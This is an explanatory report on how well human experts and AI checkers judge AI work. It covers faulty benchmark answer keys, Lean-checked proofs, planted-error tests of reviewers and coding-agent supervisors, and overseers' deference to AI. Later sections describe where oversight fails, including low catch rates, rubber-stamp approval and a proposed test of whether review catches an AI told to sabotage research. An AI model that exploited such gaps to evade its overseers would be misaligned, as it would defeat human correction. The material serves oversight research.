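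GPT-5.2's calibration error on the revised questions also fell, from 63 to 28, so much of its apparent overconfidence had come from faulty questions or keys. But the corrections didn't change the order of the seven models in the main results, so a faulty key can be good enough for ranking systems even when it gives a poor estimate of their accuracy.

The higher scores are only weak evidence that the corrections are right, since the auditors used models' answers to help find the faults. If several models shared a misconception and the auditors accepted it, the models' scores would have risen too.

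Smaller tests can use the same idea with little work. In *A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers rechecked every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong answer keys among the 25 questions in a high-school statistics exam (8%) and none in the other two exams. This method misses any wrong key that more than one model agrees with.

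### Wrong keys, ambiguous questions and outdated facts

A wrong reference answer needs to be corrected, and earlier verdicts can then be rescored. An ambiguous question needs to be rewritten or given an answer key that accepts every reasonable answer. An answer that was right when written but is now outdated needs a date. A single "error rate" that combines these three problems doesn't show how many judges were scored unfairly.

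It is often hard to tell whether a reference answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for the expected acceptance rate in speculative decoding, where one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece, when both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because rounding differs between computing methods. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1 and classed the original as incorrect. They are right in theory, but an engineer running the test on real hardware could reasonably defend the original answer.

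Another question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Metacelsus, in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, calls the question a "gotcha". Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each of which decays in about a millisecond, and they expect it would be solid at room temperature. A chemist who answered "radon" would be marked wrong despite showing no ignorance of chemistry.

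A reference answer can also become outdated after experts approve it. An answer that listed the Riemann hypothesis as unproved was correct until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

Experts also disagree about which answers are verifiable. For *HERA* (2026), which tested an AI agent that measures quantum devices, two experts graded 212 items drawn from the agent's claims. One called 24 items unverifiable and the other 51, but only 8 items were in both groups. The first expert had marked 32 of the second expert's 51 as correct. An "uncertain" category is still better than forcing a verdict, but which items end up in it depends partly on the grader. The 689 uncertain items in the revised Humanity's Last Exam might include many that a different specialist could settle.

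### Expert verdicts on proofs that later changed

First Proof published its first batch of ten problems in February 2026 and gave people a week to try them with AI. OpenAI posted its attempts on 14 February. The Sociable reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed at least six were correct, including problem 2, based on feedback from experts. By 20 February, OpenAI no longer believed its solution to problem 2 was correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) attributes the change to the project's official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

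This was one reversal among six early judgements, which is too few to estimate how often experts are wrong. But it shows that a flaw in a proof can go unnoticed through several days of expert attention. Confident writing was little help in telling whether a proof was correct. When the First Proof team tested AI models on the problems, the models produced a confident proof for every one, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American.

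An attempt at problem 7 by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, contained a fatal error that *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls "highly concealed". The correct verdict also depended on an unstated convention. Specialists on this problem assume that semisimple Lie groups are linear, which isn't true in general, so a capable mathematician from a neighbouring field could reject a step that the specialists would rightly accept.

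Reviewers also object to steps that turn out to be sound. In First Proof's second batch, one reviewer called a step unclear, but further analysis showed that it followed directly from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. A reference proof can also cause false rejections. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI grader compared AI-written proofs with an established version of Euclid's, and two experts then reviewed all 29 errors it had flagged. They overturned three, in which the grader had penalised the AI for omitting cube numbers. The reference proof covered cubes as well as squares, but the proposition didn't mention cubes.

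Mathematicians make similar mistakes in their own work. For *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected. They also built a test from the 39 AI-written proofs in First Proof's second batch, keeping only the 16 that the referees agreed were essentially flawless or agreed needed major revision.

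Keeping only the agreed cases makes the answer key more reliable but leaves out the cases that are hardest to judge. The researchers also treat the referees' list of errors as complete. If an AI checker found a real error that the two or three referees all missed, it would lose marks for a false alarm. This will probably happen more often as checkers improve.

### What computer-checked proofs change

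A proof written in a formal language such as Lean breaks an argument into steps so basic that a program can check each one, and so confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. A person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One of them took 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement of that result takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's mathematical library. A reader who trusts Lean's proof checker and the library can review those nine lines instead of the 199 pages.

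Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Formal checkers are very good at catching this kind of mistake.

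The checker can't catch mistakes in translating the statement because it has nothing to compare the translation with. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula that looks familiar can mean something else. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them and a valid proof establishes nothing useful. An audit of five common Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including counterexamples and theorems with contradictory assumptions, according to 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*.

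Software provides a clearer measure of how often translation into formal statements fails. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can fix real programming problems and prove that the fixes work. In an audit of 1,997 specifications, which formally state what the code should do, 50.2% failed, and 95.3% of those that failed were unfaithful to the intended meaning. Code could be proved to meet one of these unfaithful specifications and still do the wrong thing. Translations of well-known mathematical theorems are probably more faithful, since the terms already have agreed definitions.

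Even when software checks a proof, people still have to judge whether the code matches the mathematical claim. A dispute over Connes' rigidity conjecture, a claim about when an algebraic structure determines the group that produced it, shows how hard that can be. OpenAI announced a disproof written in 37,000 lines of Lean, and J. L. Nielsen objected the next day that it was invalid. Nielsen argued that one of the two groups in the counterexample lacks properties that the conjecture requires, and wrote Lean code for the objection too. 梦晨 recounts one possible explanation, that the group in OpenAI's code isn't the one in its written description. If so, the disproof could be correct and only the description wrong. Rerunning the checker can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what the code refers to.

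A formal proof may also cover only part of what a paper claims. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere has the standard sphere's smooth structure. The proof checker Lean accepted a counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim infinitely many counterexamples, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) distinguishes that claim from the theorem Lean checked.

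Formal checking can also find errors in published mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. All were minor and correctable. This supports both sceptics and defenders of expert review, since the referees missed many mistakes but were right about the theorem.

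### Who audits the auditors

If experts can get reference answers wrong, so can the experts who audit those answers, and anyone who audits the auditors. Adding senior reviewers doesn't solve this. A professor may be more accurate than a graduate student, but if both learned the same false fact, the professor's approval is little evidence that the answer is correct.

An independent auditor can help catch errors in reference answers, even if the auditor is no more accurate than the question writer. Suppose each is wrong on 8% of yes-or-no questions, independently of the other. They agree on about 85% of the questions, and fewer than 1% of those agreed answers are wrong. The check works much less well if the auditor reads the writer's explanation first and is persuaded by the same faulty argument, so auditors should answer the question themselves before they look at the key.

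The best evidence is something others can check without trusting the person who found it. One AI submission to First Proof's second batch relied on a false lemma, and the reviewers constructed an explicit counterexample that anyone with enough mathematics can check. An experiment or a calculation can serve the same purpose in science.

Published papers may not be fully independent evidence, because the question writer and the auditor may have relied on the same ones. AI models trained on similar text can also share mistakes, so their agreement is a better reason to re-examine an answer key than to change it. On fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success, there may be no counterexample or calculation that settles a dispute, so an audit can show that experts disagree but may not be able to show which of them is right.

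## Catch rates measured with planted errors

Researchers can test a judge by putting a known mistake into otherwise sound material and checking whether the judge finds it. This partly avoids the problem that an answer key can be wrong and an auditor may make the same mistake. Park and colleagues removed steps from moral arguments, and Ospanov and colleagues inserted errors into olympiad proofs. Planting errors also makes rare ones easier to study, because an expert doesn't have to review hundreds of sound outputs to encounter a few dozen wrong ones.

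### How the test works

Choosing the errors is the hardest part, because they should resemble mistakes that a real system would make. For *SciReview*, a test of AI systems as scientific reviewers, specialists insert a few errors into research texts written by experts. Each error must look plausible in context and have serious consequences for the research. The specialists record why each one is wrong and leave out trivial mistakes that a reader could look up. The location of an error matters too. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) separates errors within one section of a paper from inconsistencies that are harder to see from any single section, and AI checkers' success varied widely with the type of error.

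The researchers then mix the altered items with correct ones. An altered passage should match the original in length and style, because a clumsy edit would reveal the error. Judges must not know which items contain planted errors, and ideally don't know that any do.

Afterwards, the researchers count how many planted errors and how many sound items the judge rejected. The supposedly sound items may also contain natural errors, so it's worth checking each objection to them before recording it as a false alarm.

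### How many planted errors are enough

A judge who catches every planted error in a small test may still miss many others. If the judge's true miss rate is $m$ and the errors are independent, the chance of catching all 30 errors in a test is $(1-m)^{30}$. That chance is 5% when the miss rate is 9.5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score on 30 errors shows only that the miss rate is below about 9.5%. For $n$ planted errors, this upper limit is about $3/n$, so showing that a judge misses fewer than 1% of errors takes about 300 planted errors with no misses.

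Results in the middle of the range are even less precise. A judge who catches 18 of 30 errors has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Measured false alarm rates are also imprecise. A judge who accepts all 30 sound items could still be rejecting nearly 10% of correct outputs, or about 90 of the 950 in the earlier example.

Adding planted errors improves an estimate of the catch rate more than adding judges does. If ten people review the same 30 errors, the researchers get 300 verdicts, but those 30 errors may be unusually easy or hard to catch.

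### Programmers supervising a coding agent

Software suits this method because researchers can run the code to confirm that a defect is real. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that wrote short Python functions. Most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers. Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a blatant defect.

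Participants had to run a set of automatic checks before handing over the code. Code with a blatant defect failed these checks, and a comment explained the problem. Code with a silent defect passed, although it broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants readily spotted the blatant defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was less than 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it, so it was almost useless for deciding which code needed a second look.

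Most participants did some checking of their own. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects.

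| Step | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28. The most common failures came early. In 23 of the 71 tasks, people did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. About half of all attempts produced evidence of the defect, and participants usually recognised it. The main problem was that many people ran tests that couldn't reveal the defect, so advising them to check more would not have addressed it.

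Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code. Catch rates rose with programming skill, from 17% among the six beginners to 57% among the seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

The 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The experiment used only six different silent defects, and participants caught 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in another task. The 39% also measures only whether participants fixed the planted defects, so it doesn't show whether they rewrote code that was already correct.

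### Noticing an error and acting on it

A judge can notice an error and still let it through. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants recognised four defects that they failed to fix. A judge can also miss an error but work in a way that limits the damage.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured the two separately. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with its reasons, rated how much they agreed with it, and could change their own score.

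The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with others at least two points away. They analyzed 26 of these planted errors after discarding eight that failed their screening. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention deliberate changes.

Experts caught 44% of the planted errors, where a catch meant an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. They gave the same low ratings to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, with 55% of four-point changes caught compared with 29% of two-point changes. The area under the curve, a measure of discrimination, was 0.77. By the formulas given earlier, a 44% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate imply a sensitivity of about 1.1 and an area of about 0.79, close to the measured 0.77. At these rates, an expert reviewing 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, would catch 22 errors and object to 95 correct outputs.

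The experts revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. In this experiment, keeping the rating was often the right response. For example, an expert who had given a video's pacing a 4 and disagreed with the AI's planted 1 should have kept the 4.

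The more worrying revisions moved towards a planted error. They made up 17% of the revisions on planted items, or about 11 of the 312 ratings. Although the experts failed to flag 56% of the planted errors, only about 4% of their final ratings got worse because of one. Recording their own scores first probably protected them. If the AI's score had taken effect unless someone objected, most of the planted errors would have gone uncorrected.

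A single catch rate doesn't distinguish overseers who miss an error from those who notice it and approve the output anyway. An organisation that tests its overseers should record both whether they flagged the planted error and what happened to the output. People who miss errors may need better evidence or more expertise. If they notice errors and still approve, the cause is more likely to be time pressure or a procedure that makes objecting difficult.

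### Errors inserted into research papers

Medical journals tested their reviewers with planted errors long before chatbots existed. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine significant errors into reports of randomised trials. Reviewers found three of the errors on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none.

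In a 2008 experiment, 607 reviewers assessed three papers containing deliberate flaws, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. The reviewers didn't know about the flaws and found about 27% of them. An October 2026 preprint by Brian and colleagues builds on that experiment, running the same kind of test with AI. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that the 15 language models in the new test found between 53% and 96%, with Claude Opus 5.5 doing best.

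Because the models might have seen the 2008 papers during training, the researchers added a second set made from trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error (Гоменюк, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*). The best result on the newer papers was 99%, so memory of the old papers can't explain the models' success.

The gap between 27% and 96% is too large to dismiss, but it probably exaggerates the difference in ability. The human figure is 18 years old, and it counts the errors reviewers reported, which may be fewer than they noticed. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without listing the other seven. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) mentions journal reviewers who look for a fatal flaw on page three so that they can stop reading.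 Reviewers who do this catch very few of a paper's errors, though their reviews may still be good enough for an editor.

Two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, also marked the reviews in the new test. They compared each review with a fixed answer key, which leaves less room for favouritism than asking them which review was better. However, a catch rate measured this way doesn't penalise a long list of complaints that happens to include the planted errors.

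### What AI critics add, and their false complaints

The best-known test of whether AI can help human judges find planted errors is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and OpenAI trained a critic model to point out problems. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their main contribution was to filter out false reports.

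Assistance can reduce false complaints from people as well. In *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Clinical Data Cleaning* (2025), the error rate of reviewers checking clinical trial data fell from 54.67% to 8.48% when they had AI help. They also sent trial sites about a fifteenth as many queries about correct data. If the AI had simply made reviewers more suspicious, these false queries would have increased.

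The benefit in the EduPanel experiment was smaller. On the scores that the researchers hadn't altered, experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's assessment. A researcher who had read the AI's comments set that reference, which could favour the AI. The improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when Dong and colleagues used references based only on the experts' original scores. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because no group scored the videos a second time without AI help.

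Evidence on how many false complaints AI reviewers make is mixed. King and Worthington compared Claude Opus 4.8 with well-paid academic reviewers on 124 papers, none with planted errors, and found that incorrect claims were about a third as common in the AI's reviews. But a long review can still contain many false complaints even if the rate is low. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) describes an AI review with more than 30 points. Journals normally require authors to answer every point, so using AI saves the reviewer time but makes more work for the authors.

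AI critics may also be more useful for some errors than for others. James Zou, who worked on a randomised trial of AI assistance covering roughly 20,000 peer reviews, says in Stanford HAI's *AI's growing role as scientific peer reviewer* that AI is strongest on "objective, checkable inconsistencies" and weaker on novelty and significance. Planted errors are almost always checkable, since researchers need to be certain they are wrong. Tests with planted errors therefore probably overstate how useful critics would be across a reviewer's whole job.

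### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that the planted errors may be the wrong kind. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but argues that finding errors inserted into clinical trials has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences. Reviewers there also have to judge whether the experiment was worth doing and whether the conclusions follow.

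In the EduPanel experiment, a video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, contained an error nobody had planted: it placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. EduPanel had deliberately excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video. This made the test fairer to the experts but removed the kind of error they were least able to catch, so their catch rate on natural errors could well be below 44%.

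An estimate of how many errors remain can be far off if natural errors are harder or easier to catch than planted ones. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, a rate of 60%, and also find 30 natural errors. If they catch natural errors at the same rate, there were 30/0.6 = 50, and 20 remain. If they catch them at half that rate, there were 30/0.3 = 100, and 70 remain.

Researchers can instead test judges on natural errors that were discovered later. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) tested AI checkers on papers withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv. Alexis Akira Toda gave several AI models four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that he had helped identify or correct. None of the models found a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). That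 is far below the 96% on planted errors, but Toda used only four papers and older models, and a subtle error in a proof may be much harder to find than a faulty trial design.

Natural errors found later don't directly give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many are still hidden. Jané and Mvududu (2026), in *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*, describe an initiative whose first two audits of published trials found 139 research integrity violations. The flawed trials had been cited by 26 clinical guidelines and 94 systematic reviews. The audits show that serious problems get past reviewers, but not what share. If a company's reviewers stop 80 defects and 20 more turn up after release, the catch rate is at most 80%, and that upper limit falls with every further defect found. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used an AI checker to count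 errors in published AI papers. An AI checker makes large samples possible but misses any error it can't recognise.

The other part of the objection is that people search harder when they expect errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the second round, and the catch rate on silent defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The share who went beyond the compulsory tests stayed at about 92%, but their checks were better targeted and they more often recognised what they had found. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the second-round figure still shouldn't be applied to programmers who have no particular reason to expect a defect.

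Any extra alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people made those 11 attempts, so this evidence is tentative.

Organisations can reduce the effect of expectation by planting errors in routine work without announcing them. A hospital might add a few altered reports to a doctor's usual queue, or a company might place one dangerous command among a coding agent's permission requests. If the reviewer accepts a planted error, someone has to remove it before it does harm. The errors also have to be rare, since frequent ones would change the conditions the test is meant to measure. At one a week, testing one person on 30 errors would take about seven months. Pooling results across a department is faster, but the average could hide one very poor reviewer.

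*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a similar approach that Chan and colleagues propose for AI companies. A company would test whether its everyday oversight catches an AI system instructed to sabotage research. It would also look at defects discovered later and check how much human and automated review each one had received. Using both methods makes sense because planted sabotage gives a known number of errors, and the later defects show whether the planted ones were realistic.

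### Testing whether people understand the work

An overseer may miss an error because they don't understand the work well enough to know what to check. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* ran the tests and accepted the code without understanding all of the implementation. Bodkin and colleagues think that AI companies face this problem on a much larger scale. They cite Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

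In a proposed comprehension audit, independent auditors select a piece of research and question the people responsible for it. The format resembles an oral thesis defence, and the researchers can't use AI during it. Together, they must show a thorough understanding of the design, what the code does and how they carried out the work, and good familiarity with the findings and analysis. They don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands.

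If the team fails, it must stop developing the work, and any release that depends on it, until it fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check more carefully when they might be audited, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more.

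The audits could expose a researcher who approved an experiment without understanding it, even one who happened to catch the planted errors. But they wouldn't measure a catch rate, because someone could explain the billing code well in an audit and still not think to test it with a refund.

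## Deference to the system being judged

An overseer who understands the work and has time to check it may still approve an output only because the system is usually right. This is deference, which means adopting the system's answer because the system gave it rather than because the overseer checked it. Deference is often sensible, which makes it a difficult problem for oversight. As a system improves, overseers have more reason to agree with it, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that any particular output is correct.

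### Deference, reliance and bias

A doctor who signs off on X-ray software's report of no fracture without looking at the image is deferring to the software. Whether this deference is also warranted reliance depends on separate evidence of the software's accuracy. If careful tests show that the software misses fewer fractures than doctors do, following it is reasonable, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

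Automation bias, as Recchia and colleagues define it, is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. For example, a doctor might notice a faint line in a bone but dismiss it because the software found nothing. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, whatever its source, so it can also make people rely on a machine too little. A compliance guide for hospitals, *The EU AI Act*, warns of clinicians who favour an AI's conclusion when it matches their own first assessment and dismiss it when it doesn't.

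*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation and their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, because the probability alone doesn't show whether people follow the AI at the right times. It compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task.

Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the available evidence would let an ideal judge identify and reverse ten of its errors, for a score of 90. A judge who never overrules the system scores 80, and the whole loss comes from relying on it too much. Another judge overrules ten answers, but only five of them were wrong. This judge corrects five errors and introduces five, so the score is again 80. Telling this judge to trust the system less would not help, because they already overrule it as often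 as the ideal judge does, but on the wrong questions.

### Always agreeing with a system that is right 99% of the time

An overseer who always agrees with a system that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time. The overseer's verdicts carry no information about the system, because they would be the same whatever the system produced. The table compares this overseer with the one from the earlier example, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs, when each reviews 1,000 outputs.

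| Overseer | System right 99% of the time | System right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 99% accurate, rejects 0 | 90% accurate, rejects 0 |
| Checks each output | 89.7% accurate, rejects 105 | 87% accurate, rejects 150 |

The overseer who checks is less accurate in both columns than the one who always agrees. But when the system gets worse, the checking overseer's rejections rise from 105 to 150, enough for a manager to notice. The overseer who always agrees approves everything before and after, so a company that used those approvals to estimate the system's accuracy would get 100% both times, and a developer who used them as a training signal would give every output the same reward.

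By the formula given earlier, an overseer who catches 60% of errors could beat the system's 99% accuracy only if they wrongly rejected fewer than about 0.6% of correct outputs. An overseer who is paid for accuracy and wrongly rejects more than that would do better to stop checking. But the 99% figure that justifies this deference has to come from people who did check.

### Research that made people more confident in wrong answers

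Recchia and colleagues tested whether people who know that a system is usually right can still find its mistakes. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers in the UK answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, then did so again after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and once more after researching the question online for about 20 minutes without chatbots. Half of the participants also got six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

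A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly. Participants initially gave the correct option a probability of about 54%, based on their average log odds. Their final answers were right 74% of the time without the list of research questions and 73% with it, so neither group did better than it would have by always agreeing with GPT-4.

The list made no significant difference, and the results are precise enough to make a benefit of more than a point or two unlikely. It may have failed because the suggestions were poor, so better guidance might still help. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

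Participants did respond to the quality of the answers to some extent. Between their first and last probability estimates, the odds they gave GPT-4's answer grew by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. But their confidence in its wrong answers also rose, and kept rising during the 20 minutes of research meant to test them. Recchia and colleagues offered the second of their two waves of participants $15 for each correct answer, but confidence in the wrong answers rose in that wave too.

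Becoming more confident in a wrong answer after research isn't always a mistake. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that research would turn up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A judge who finds no contradiction, as will happen with 60% of wrong answers, should become about 83% confident. A judge who finds one should drop to about 27%. Averaged over the wrong answers, confidence falls from 75% to about 60%. Whatever the exact numbers, a judge who interprets evidence correctly will on average lose confidence in wrong answers.

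The participants' average confidence in wrong answers went up instead. Their explanations suggest confirmation bias, although online material about those 12 questions may have been unusually misleading. Many participants thought that if they found no contradiction, that was good evidence for the answer, even when they had understood little of what they read. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

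Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who saw them. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and wasn't randomly assigned, but the wider spread is what one would expect if seeing the answers pulled both strong and weak researchers towards GPT-4's own score.

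Comparing people's independent answers with GPT-4's can show which answers need a second look, even if it doesn't raise accuracy. On two-option questions, if a person is right 73% of the time, GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 62% of questions, and 89% of those shared answers will be right. Where they disagree, GPT-4 will be right only about 53% of the time.

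In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 people could question GPT-3.5 freely before answering four questions each. Each person's set included exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong (37.5%). In 20 of those 72 cases, though, the model's replies during the conversation had supported the right answer, so the participant didn't have to catch an error. Overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that participants also abandoned about 18% of the model's correct answers, introducing roughly 100 errors.

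Before the conversation, half of these participants read the model's arguments for both options. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did better than the rest on the questions the model had got wrong. This fits the better results for debate described earlier, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned to compare the groups on those questions, so the finding needs repeating.

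Other recent work also shows higher confidence without higher accuracy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments in which Shaw and Nave let 1,372 people consult an AI assistant on reasoning puzzles. Faulty advice made people less accurate than they were with no assistant, but consulting the assistant made them more confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

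### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues got much more encouraging results. People working with a model did better than either did alone. In their reanalysis, Recchia and colleagues used the transcripts to find out why. On the exam questions, longer conversations went with worse answers, the opposite of what should have happened if people had been exposing the model's mistakes by questioning it. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got the wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

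Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the others. The transcripts don't prove this. People presumably ask more about harder questions, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if asking the model helped. Conversation length also had no clear relation to accuracy on the timed reading questions, whose answers participants couldn't have known in advance because they hadn't had time to finish the stories.

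A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score well without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 47.5. A model is right on 60% of the questions the person knows and 60% of the others. If the person answers the 30 and copies the model on the other 70, the expected score is 30 + 42 = 72, well above the person's 47.5 and the model's 60.

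The advantage shrinks as the model improves. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy scores 96.5%, only 1.5 points more than the model alone. If the person is also wrong about 5% of what they think they know, the advantage disappears. The strategy corrects errors only on questions where the person didn't need the model. So when a person and a model together do better than either alone in an experiment, that is weak evidence that people can oversee a system that knows more than they do.

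### A heart-sound classifier that got steadily worse

Deference is most dangerous when a reliable system starts to malfunction. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the advice themselves to control how often it was wrong.

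Participants read that the system had been 96% accurate in tests. Its advice was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and its visual display also came from different recordings, which was meant as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the advice before they gave a verdict. The other half listened and recorded a verdict first, and could change it after seeing the advice. Researchers call this second procedure a cognitive forcing technique because it makes people think about the case for themselves. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people catch the bad advice.

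Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. All the advice on the last ten was wrong, so they went along with it 42% of the time. Only six of the 48 mentioned the declining reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting less reliable.

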